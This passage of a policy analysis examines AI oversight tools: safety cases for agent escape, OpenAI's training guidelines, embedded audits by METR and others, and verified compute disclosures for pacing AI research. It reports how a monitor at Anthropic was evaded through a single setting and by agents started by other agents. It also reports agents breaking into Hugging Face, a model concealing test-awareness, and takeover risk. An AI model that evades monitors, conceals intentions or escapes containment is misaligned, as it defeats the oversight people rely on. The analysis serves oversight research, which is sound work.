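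The monitoring system then has to stop those agents. Charnock and colleagues cite work by METR in which monitors caught 52% of harmful behaviour on average, and 80% when they could read the model's reasoning. If the developer's monitor stops 80% of escaped agents in time, two of the 10 could still do harm, so the evidence does not support the main claim. With 30,000 failed attempts instead of 300, the upper limit would fall from 10 escapes to 0.1, or 0.02 after monitoring.

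The improved figure depends on two assumptions that a reviewer should challenge. The first is that the developer's escape attempts are at least as skilful as the agents' attempts at the end of the run. The second is that the monitor is as good at catching escaped agents as it was at catching the agents in its tests, though an agent clever enough to escape may be unusually good at hiding. Writing out the safety case is valuable largely because it reveals these assumptions, which a test report containing only "300 attempts, no escapes" would have hidden.

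### OpenAI's guidelines and who would review a case

OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and unexpected behaviour appears at each level of ability.

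The documentation would cover how training shapes the model's behaviour and how the developer contains and monitors the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* gives some of these details for OpenAI. The company would have people and AI agents clean up training tasks that a model could cheat on, and would stop a run if the model recognised too often that it was being tested. Automated graders would not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because rewarding particular reasoning could teach a model to hide its intentions. OpenAI would also store transcripts so that nobody could alter them later.

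The review would take place mostly inside the company. According to 卜's account for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another team member would first write a "dissent report" that looks for flaws in the safety case and separately estimates the risk. The training team would have to respond. The case would then go to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom could veto the run. OpenAI's internal oversight bodies could read the case, and auditors would get enough access to check that it was valid.

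If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time, the training run would pause automatically. If somebody found a problem that undermined the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI would use a prepared plan to pause every affected run. The senior leader responsible for the training would answer for the safety case in their performance review. After a serious incident, the company would publish its findings and what it had changed.

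These rules are strong as written, and the individual vetoes are especially useful because the other executives could not outvote one who was worried. But everyone with a veto works for a company that wants the model finished. An outside auditor could tell them the case was weak but could not stop the run. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and it can change them at any time.

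They also cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use by staff or customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. According to the post, OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools. A regulator could require these reviews by law and have its own experts read the safety cases, which would turn a company procedure into something close to a licence.

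### Three depths of audit

In the shallowest kind of audit, the auditor compares a developer's records with its published promises or with the law, looking for gaps and contradictions. This is cheap and reasonably quick, but the developer chooses how to describe its systems. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal activity. Even such a small share can include the most dangerous activity, such as the unmonitored evaluations behind the Hugging Face break-in, and an auditor who checked only the total would have had no reason to ask about them.

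In the next kind, auditors test the model from outside, usually by sending it questions and tasks over the internet. This gives them their own evidence of what the model can do, but only for the version the developer provides. Some warning signs appear during training and later become harder to see. During training designed to make OpenAI's o3 more capable, for example, the share of cases in which it mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. If a model learns to leave such remarks out of its written reasoning, a test of the final version may miss this warning sign.

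The deepest audits are embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators get roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee. Such access helped METR find flaws in Anthropic's monitor during its first assessment there, in March 2026. The monitor covered activity only if it was labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and changing a single setting removed the label. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR also found that the monitor missed agents started by other agents, and that simple tricks could fool the monitor even when it had been warned about them.

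### What embedded evaluators need to see

Charnock and colleagues concentrate on three areas of a company's internal use of AI. The first is monitoring. Evaluators need to check what share of the agents' activity the monitors cover, test whether the monitors catch harmful activity sent through the live system, and trace past alerts to find out whether a person read them in time. Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not thoroughly evaluated the human-review stage of its monitoring.

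Auditors also need to examine the limits on what AI agents can access. They should read the rules for giving agents passwords, tools and computing power, and have capable models try to break out of the environments the company actually uses. These limits can vary even within one developer. Anthropic, for example, isolates only some of its internal agents. When Charnock and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet tried an embedded assessment of these controls. Companies may resist one because a description of their defences would help an attacker.

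Alignment, the last area, requires the most sensitive material. Evaluators would need versions of the model saved at different points in training, a random sample of its training tasks, and the developer's own test results from each stage. They could then look for a bad tendency that rises during training and suddenly disappears, which might mean that the model had learned to conceal it. A developer's standard tests can miss even severe misalignment. Anthropic's automated evaluations failed to detect it in a model called Hacker-Opus, although that model was very willing to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

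Documents, interviews and direct access to systems each make up for weaknesses in the others. Staff may know about a shortcut that isn't in any document, and a live test can show that a safeguard described in good faith doesn't work. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. If the company refuses a request, it should have to give a specific reason.

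Timing affects what evaluators can learn. A developer that chooses when to be audited may do so only when it expects a good result, and a fixed date gives it time to prepare. An audit after an incident is timely but may come after the harm is done. Unannounced visits avoid these problems, but they are expensive to organise because evaluators need vetting, equipment and supervision. Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer a continuous presence, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The US nuclear regulator already stations at least two inspectors at each power plant, and bank examiners work permanently inside the country's largest banks.

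A company can receive a critical report from an embedded assessment and change nothing. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a named senior employee be responsible for the company's response, that the company publish a plan for each recommendation it accepts, and that serious disagreements go to its board. If the board did not resolve a disagreement, evaluators would take it to a government body, though no such body has a settled role in the current arrangements.

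### What Anthropic has done since its pledge

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to bring independent evaluators into the company permanently. Six days later, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity to evaluate AI. In the announcement, Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for their work.

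Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has six people, with company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information, such as customers' data and legally privileged material, and METR may say publicly if it thinks a removal was unjustified.

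Anthropic has set up three levels of access for evaluators, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains, and METR is so far the only organisation at the highest. At the lowest, evaluators such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish.

METR's access has limits too. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that the team does not normally see the design of Anthropic's models, because evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak the secrets. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see the embedded team's work. These restrictions are reasonable, but Anthropic decides when to make an exception, so the evaluators could miss a danger that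 arises from the design.

### What OpenAI has done since its pledge

Altman made a similar promise on the same day as Amodei. Early in October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any secrets. OpenAI replied that all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.

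Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Either way, the dispute matters for audits. Embedded evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them, and staff who have seen colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outsiders may be more guarded.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter commentary, quotes the terms at length.

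| Organisation | Task at OpenAI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what employees say |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
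| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The commentary welcomes the projects and considers all four organisations credible, but concludes that the projects do not fulfil Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal messages, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and none of them is assigned to check whether it follows its own safety rules. The three dismissed researchers make the same criticism. OpenAI presents the projects as a first phase, and has agreed in principle to a broader METR study of its monitoring and a longer one by Transluce in early 2027.

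On the published terms, Anthropic has come considerably closer to its pledge. Its evaluators can follow a problem from one part of the company to another, whereas OpenAI's evaluators mostly answer questions agreed in advance. But OpenAI's projects may produce better evidence on those questions, since Apollo will see training data, saved versions of models and records of what the monitors flagged. METR had not yet published results from inside Anthropic when these terms became public, so it is too early to say how well the broader access works.

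### Independence, staff and power to compel

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does not fit this standard well, because it plans to build a large evaluation business with a company that it will evaluate, and it could lose a valuable partner if its report were harsh. Nothing suggests that Accenture would soften its findings, but financial auditors face the same pressure, and their regulators do not rely only on auditors' good character.

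ARI borrows several protections from finance. Developers would pay audit fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the auditors. No auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, audit teams would rotate, and rules would restrict moves between auditing firms and the companies they examine. In the final phase, each developer would choose one auditor for each kind of risk and the government would assign another. If the two reached very different conclusions, officials would investigate. Assigning a second auditor is the most useful of these protections, because a lenient auditor would know that one chosen by the government was examining the same evidence.

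Evaluators who stay in one company for years may come to share its outlook. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company review the findings from time to time. They also recommend a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor, mainly to protect trade secrets. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

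Staff may be harder to find than money. The investigation at OpenAI was planned for two days on site but took six, and the evaluators spent about $400,000 on AI models to help analyse the records. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts. Few organisations can do this work, and evaluators sent into a company can't do research or test other models while they are there.

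None of the embedded evaluators can force a company to hand over anything. Their access comes from contracts, which a developer can write narrowly or decline to renew. Charnock and colleagues mention clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. They also point out that a company that accepts a voluntary audit takes on a risk that it could avoid by refusing, because a court can order the disclosure of what an auditor finds. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court made the company produce its security consultant's report.

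The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, is voluntary and does not change this, but a law can. Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest developers, and the European Commission can already demand information and fine a company that refuses. Under ARI's plan, government examiners would inspect every covered developer, and an incident report or an employee complaint could lead to an extra inspection. Officials could then require answers, and private evaluators could contribute their expertise.

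### What each instrument reaches

The table below compares the three instruments on the practices that compute data do not show. The comparison assumes that officials set a clear licensing standard, the developer writes its safety case honestly, and auditors work inside the company with broad access.

| Practice | Licence | Safety case | Embedded audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of testing | Can require particular tests and a minimum result | Explains why the tests are sufficient | Can repeat the tests and look for what they miss |
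| Deception or disregard of instructions | Can block a model that fails, if the tests reveal the problem | Weak if the model recognises tests | Can compare versions from different stages of training |
| Containment | Can require isolation | Presents the results of escape attempts | Can attack the live system |
| Security of parameters and research secrets | Can require protections before training starts | Can set out the protections and their tests | Can inspect access records, if the company allows it |
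| Use of models inside the company | Only if permission covers internal use | Only if the developer must write a case for it | Can see what agents do and which permissions they have |
| Response to warnings | Officials can suspend permission | Names who can stop a run | Can trace past alerts and question staff, but not order a stop |

Licensing works best when the regulator knows what to require and needs the power to enforce it, while an embedded audit is most useful when nobody outside the company yet knows what to ask. A safety case links the two by giving the auditor specific claims to test and the official a decision to make.

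### Ten times as many developers

ARI expects government examiners to remain competent but to run out of time as the number of covered developers grows. For example, examining each developer once for each of five kinds of risk would take 50 examinations with 10 developers and 500 with 100.

In the middle phase of ARI's plan, an accredited private firm would examine each developer alongside the government. This would double the number of examinations to 1,000, and officials would still carry out 500 of them. The government's workload would fall only in the final phase, when two private firms replaced it for most examinations. If officials then kept 10% of the 1,000, they would do 100, still twice as many as they did for the original 10 developers. ARI acknowledges that no healthy market of private auditors exists today and that one may never develop.

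Embedded teams are even harder to scale. METR's team at Anthropic has six evaluators. At that size, 10 developers would need 60 people and 100 would need 600. The obstacle might be recruitment rather than money, because the work calls for skills close to those of a senior alignment researcher, and AI companies want to hire the same people. Anthropic and Accenture's planned investment of about $400 million a year would pay for 800 evaluators at $500,000 each.

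Safety cases are easier to scale because each developer pays to write its own, but reviewing them is no easier, especially if every major training run needs a new case. Standard formats would save reviewers some time, as would AI systems that check the evidence. However, the agents in the OpenAI investigation were unreliable, which suggests that people would have to check much of these systems' work.

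A regulator overseeing 100 developers would therefore have to examine some more closely than others. It could reserve embedded teams for the companies with the newest abilities and the most autonomous internal agents, and use documents and outside tests for the rest. Many of the additional developers would probably reproduce abilities that examiners had already studied, so existing tests could cover much of what their models can do. Those tests would not reveal careless security or ignored alerts, so the regulator would also need random inspections and protected ways for employees to report problems.

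## Compute records as evidence in an audit of the developer

Auditors working inside a company can use its compute records to check its claims. If the company says it has paused a training run, or that it monitors every AI agent its staff use, an auditor can compare the claim with a record of what ran on the company's chips. This is different from using compute to choose which developer to examine, or relying on it instead of an examination.

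The most developed version of this idea appeared in November 2026. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposed that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between uses, and that independent auditors verify the reports. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and proposes policy. A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) described how a company could do this. All three writers want companies to start "pacing" AI, which means delaying when it reaches a given level of ability. Their main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that makes AI stronger.

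### From chip logs to a published disclosure

The company first logs every workload and the chip-hours it used. Dean and Larsen divide workloads into four types and want different details for each. The last column below is an inference from those details, not part of their proposal.

| Type of workload | What the log records | What an auditor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development (R&D) | Owner, chips, time, code and data sets, the agent that started the job, anything the job started | Whether the work could make models more capable |
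| Inference for customers | Account, chips, time, model, tokens, whether the output feeds into training, and the transcript if the company keeps one | Whether the company was serving customers or also producing training data |
| Internal inference | The same, plus any AI research jobs the model launched | Which models take part in research |
| Monitoring | Owner, chips, time, model, tokens, the workloads it monitors, and the transcript if the company may keep one | Which workloads nobody monitors |

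The links between entries may be as useful as the totals. OpenAI had not run its reasoning monitors on the evaluations from which its agents broke into Hugging Face. A log like this would have listed those evaluations as internal inference with no monitoring job attached. An auditor could then have asked why they were not monitored, although the log would not have shown the break-in itself.

Many large companies already have records to build on. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that they log compute by project, and it wants common accounting standards so that outsiders can compare the totals.

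The next step is to convert the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-hours. The conversion rate can change the result considerably. Suppose a company uses 100 million hours on a new chip for research and 100 million hours on H100s for everything else. If an hour on the new chip counts as two H100-hours, research takes 67% of the company's compute. If it counts as three, research takes 75%. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their conversion rates.

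AI systems and human reviewers then classify each workload by whether it contributes to capabilities. Workloads that contribute include training stronger models, experimenting on algorithms and data, producing or filtering data, and any internal inference that supports such work. The company also estimates how much compute was idle because chips were spare, broken or not yet in service. Without that estimate, an auditor could not tell whether a gap in the log came from an idle chip or a missing entry.

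The company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 projects, chosen at random and weighted by compute, from the work it classified as not contributing to capabilities. If 10% of the compute in this category really went to capability research, the chance that all 30 draws would miss it is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If the mislabelled share were 2%, the chance would be 0.98^30, or about 55%. Both figures assume that a reader could recognise a mislabelled project from the company's own description.

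Dean and Larsen want an outside auditor to verify the disclosure and the company to face penalties for misreporting. They would begin by putting the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it to financial filings or a dedicated regulation. The safety framework may be a weak place for it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and keeps a separate safety policy, and worries that companies will treat the legal version as a formality. Financial filings are a stronger choice, because a false statement to investors can lead to lawsuits. Executives could still lie, or staff could mislead them, but Dean and Larsen expect that a chief executive who has to sign the figures would want the company to check them thoroughly.

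### One disclosure worked through

Dean and Larsen illustrate the scheme with two sets of percentages, one for a company that is not pacing and one for the same company after it has moved compute away from capability research. To convert the first set into chip-hours, suppose the company has the equivalent of 1 million H100s, which provide 336 million H100-hours over two weeks (336 hours).

| Use of compute | Without pacing | H100-hours without pacing | With pacing |
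|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 63.8 million | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the output reused for training | 2% | 6.7 million | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 13.4 million | 11% |
| Capability R&D | 64% | 215.0 million | 19% |
| Other R&D, including safety research | 4% | 13.4 million | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 23.5 million | 7% |

The company's total for capabilities is 66% without pacing, because the 2% of customer work that it reuses for training counts too. With pacing the total is 20%.

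An auditor could first check that the log is complete. If the entries, including idle time, added up to only 302 million hours, about 34 million would be missing, which is what 100,000 H100s would provide in two weeks. The auditor could then check whether the company had classified a sample of entries correctly. If it had, the auditor could confirm that the company used 4% of its compute on misuse classifiers, but would have to test the classifiers to find out whether they caught any misuse.

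The closest thing to a real disclosure is in the documents Anthropic filed in October before its initial public offering. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% went to serving customers, up to 7% to free access to its Claude models, and at least 66% to training, research and internal use. The last figure matches Dean and Larsen's example only by coincidence. It measures dollars, not chip-hours, and does not separate capability research from safety research or from staff's everyday use of Claude. Anthropic also does not disclose how it decides the split or how much computing it does on each of its four kinds of chip.

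### Do safeguards need a full inventory?

Lifland makes a stronger claim for these disclosures, arguing that even rules about safeguards often require a full inventory of a company's compute. Suppose a rule requires the company to monitor every internal agent, and an auditor finds a monitor on every workload in the log. The company might still be running unmonitored agents on chips that are not in the log. The auditor therefore has to verify both that the company uses the visible compute as it claims and that it has no other compute.

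Lifland adds that every such rule needs a fallback for companies that do not meet it. If the fallback is to stop training, somebody has to confirm that training has stopped in every data centre. He has only medium confidence in the overall argument, and he limits this part of it to "many types of safeguards".

The argument is convincing for some rules but not for others.

| Rule | Does an auditor need a full inventory? | Reason |
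|---|---|---|
| Monitor every internal agent | Yes | One unmonitored cluster breaks the rule |
| Keep a new model out of AI research for a set period | Yes | Staff could use the model on any of the company's chips |
| Stop all training until a fault is corrected | Yes | Training could continue at any site |
| Test a model before releasing it to the public | No | The release is public, and the auditor can ask for that model's results |
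| Limit who can copy a model's parameters | It would help little | A copy can sit in ordinary storage without using any AI chips |
| Protect employees who report dangers | No | The rule concerns how managers treat people |

A regulator needs an inventory when a safeguard must apply everywhere, because a single exception could cause the harm. It doesn't need one when the rule concerns one public event or the treatment of staff. The need also depends on the penalty. A regulator must know what every chip is doing if it orders a halt, but not if it fines a company or blocks a public release.

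Where an inventory of chips is needed, it has to be nearly complete. If a company with 1 million H100 equivalents left out 5% of them, the missing 50,000 would be more than the roughly 38,000 needed to train a model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Epoch AI's outside estimates are too rough to reveal a gap of that size. An auditor would do better to compare the inventory with the company's purchase records and cloud bills.

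### What an error of 6% would mean

Dean and Larsen say that their basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. Once a company's research depends on the figures in its disclosure, its staff have strong reasons to classify work favourably or leave some of it out. Dean and Larsen estimate that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure.

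That figure comes from an argument about how a stronger audit should perform, not from an audit of a real company. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) say that they published quickly because the matter was urgent and that they are not very confident in any particular detail.

The effect of the 6% error also depends on what it is a percentage of. Suppose a company is allowed to spend up to 15% of its compute on capability research and reports spending exactly that. If the error is 6% of the reported figure, the true share is at most about 16%. If the error is 6% of the company's total compute, the true share could be as high as 21%, two-fifths over the limit.

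Even the larger error would be tolerable if the aim were to slow research, because a company that really used 21% would still be far below the 66% in the example. The same error could be serious for a safeguard that must apply everywhere, because 6% of the company's compute is 60,000 H100 equivalents. For comparison, the monitoring gaps at OpenAI amounted to less than 0.1% of its internal activity by its own count.

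Physical measurements could give auditors evidence that does not come from the company's own software. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current flowing into an AI chip for 23.4 hours while the chip was idle, training or running inference. He used only the idle and inference recordings to teach a detection program what permitted work looks like. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had tried to disguise. When it monitored the current continuously, it caught all 188 disguised episodes, usually within seconds.

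The method produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. A single alarm is little to base a rate on, but if each of 40,000 chips had its own monitor and the rate held, the auditor would receive about 4,500 false alarms an hour. The auditor also needs a trustworthy recording of permitted work. Somebody will notice if the recording leaves out a kind of permitted work, because the monitor will give constant false alarms, but a corrupt recording can make the monitor miss training without any sign of a problem. The method detects training, so it would not help an auditor decide whether the training was for safety or capability research.

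Another technique could let an auditor check whether the model named in a log entry produced the reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), Anthropic and its partners have built a prototype that mathematically proves that a specific model generated a specific reply. Producing a proof takes about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary inference, so a company could not do it for every request. If the auditor asked for proofs for one request in 10,000, they would add less than 1% to the company's inference compute. The prototype's developers do not promise that the running code matches the design they proved correct.

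### Capability research and safety research

Measuring compute is easier than deciding what it was used for. Dean and Larsen count work as capability research if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. They admit they cannot give a crisp definition and there are many edge cases. They think the imprecision is acceptable as long as a company cannot gain much capability from work outside the category.

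Their rule makes it harder to pass off capability research as safety research, but it also subjects some real safety research to the limit. Suppose a team trains a model to notice and report its own mistakes. This would make users safer, but it would probably also make the model better at long tasks. Under a 15% limit, the project would compete for compute with the company's next big training run, and managers might cancel it even though it was one of the more useful safety projects.

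AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, is more pessimistic about whether outsiders can draw this line. It predicts that most research will mix safety and capability work, and that companies will know much more about their projects than any regulator. It therefore suggests that auditors check whether the company has published the work. A company would have to use a minimum share of its compute for safety research and release the code and results. It could still do capability research with that compute, but it would fund that research alone while its competitors shared the benefit.

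If experiments are published, a company will not want to use its best algorithms in them, and safety research on older or simplified systems may be less relevant to the models that worry people most. The AI Futures Project would let companies withhold some details, such as a model's design, and auditors would rule on requests to withhold more. It would start with a minimum of 5% of compute, low enough to do little damage if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and later raise the minimum to perhaps 25%.

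### What auditors would have to see

To classify research jobs, auditors have to read code, look at data sets and talk to the people who ran the experiments. The AI Futures Project wants auditors to have the same access as a privileged employee, though it thinks protected interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties for cheating were severe.

Companies have been reluctant to give this much access, partly to protect their intellectual property, as thezvi notes. The log would be especially sensitive because it would list every experiment a company runs. METR's team inside Anthropic does not normally see the design of the company's models, but an auditor who read the research code would often learn it. Customers' privacy also limits the audit, because the log has no transcripts for customers whose agreements bar the company from keeping any data.

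David (in Somerville)'s *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the tools for checking workloads without seeing their secrets are not yet ready to deploy. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments need not wait for them. It proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies, with read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and compute records. This would probably give auditors enough evidence, but each government would have to let its main rival's inspectors read some of its companies' most valuable secrets.

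### Limiting compute to slow AI research

Dean and Larsen want verified disclosures mainly so that companies or governments can limit the compute that goes into capability research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay to an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI progress driven by AI research. They think this delay would probably not prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* also favours a hard cap on the compute companies use for internal research, which it considers more attractive than taxes on AI use, bans on new data centres or six-month pauses in training.

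Lifland explains why limiting research might work better than delaying large training runs. If researchers kept improving their methods during the delay, the company would accumulate improvements that it could apply all at once when training resumed, and that a foreign government could steal in the meantime. Capping research compute would slow the improvements themselves.

A cap set as a percentage of a company's compute allows more capability research as the company grows. In Dean and Larsen's example, pacing reduces capability work from 66% of the company's compute to 20%. If the company then tripled its number of chips, 20% of the new total would equal 60% of the old one, nearly as much as capability research used before the cap. That would still be much less than the company would use without the cap, but keeping research at the slower pace would require lowering the percentage as the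 company grew.

Another problem with a fixed percentage, according to the AI Futures Project, is that most of the extra time would come while AI was still fairly weak. Time is more valuable later, when the risks are greater and AI systems can help with safety research. In principle, the project would prefer a limit on risk, under which outside assessors would use safety cases to judge how dangerous each company's work was. A company that caught a model misbehaving would then have a reason to withdraw it, not just to slow down. But such judgements are subjective, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. A compute limit is cruder, but it applies the same number to every company, and auditors can check it.

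Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that pacing has no agreed meaning and that many of the proposed mechanisms are flawed. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, companies that agreed on a cap among themselves could also break American competition law, because a court might see the cap as an agreement between rivals to restrict output. This legal risk is a good reason for a government to set any cap.

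The usual objection to a cap on compute is that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that limits on compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

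### The Institute for Progress's more cautious plan

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also proposed moving resources away from the riskiest AI research, but only once a company's automated AI research crossed a threshold for severe risk that the government had defined in advance. The company would then have incentives to shift compute and staff towards spreading the benefits of existing AI or making further automation safer. Lifland, by contrast, wants companies to begin pacing as soon as possible.

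Fist, Khan and colleagues at the institute set out the preparations in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, so they look for measures that would be worthwhile even if automated research turned out to be harmless. The measures should also cost little, not put careful companies at a disadvantage, and not create a regulator that would be easy to misuse.

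Fist and colleagues are also more cautious than Dean and Larsen about disclosure. They want companies to publish much more about how far they have automated their research, and they consider the commercial risks manageable, but they would not make this mandatory. They would legally require disclosure only about risk management, incidents, whistleblower protections and the values a model is trained to follow. Dean and Larsen's compute figures would fit best among the technical information that Fist and colleagues would leave voluntary, but Dean and Larsen eventually want regulation with serious penalties.

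The two plans overlap, because the institute's plan would also need something like a verified disclosure if the threshold were ever crossed. A government cannot tell whether a company has moved compute out of risky research unless it knows how the company used its compute before and after the move. A log of compute use would take time to build and test, which is a reason to start it early, even if companies keep the figures confidential until the threshold is crossed.

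### Whether any company has adopted the scheme

No company appears to have adopted verified compute allocation disclosures. The nearest commitments are Anthropic's. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art before using that model for research to make the next generation more capable. Safety and security research may continue during the wait.

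Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see the training start, and that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research during the 14 days. It still accepts that some delay probably took place, because Anthropic had already mentioned one in its filing to investors, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

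A verified log would address much of this criticism. An auditor could use it to check that no large training run began before January and that the new model did not launch any capability research jobs during the 14 days. The auditor, not Anthropic, would decide doubtful cases. But the log would not show whether security had improved enough by January to justify going ahead.

Amodei also wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. His five proposed principles for legislation include outside audits and embedded evaluators, but not compute disclosures. Yet the waiting period would have to cover all of a company's chips, so the evaluators would need a complete record of its compute to enforce it.
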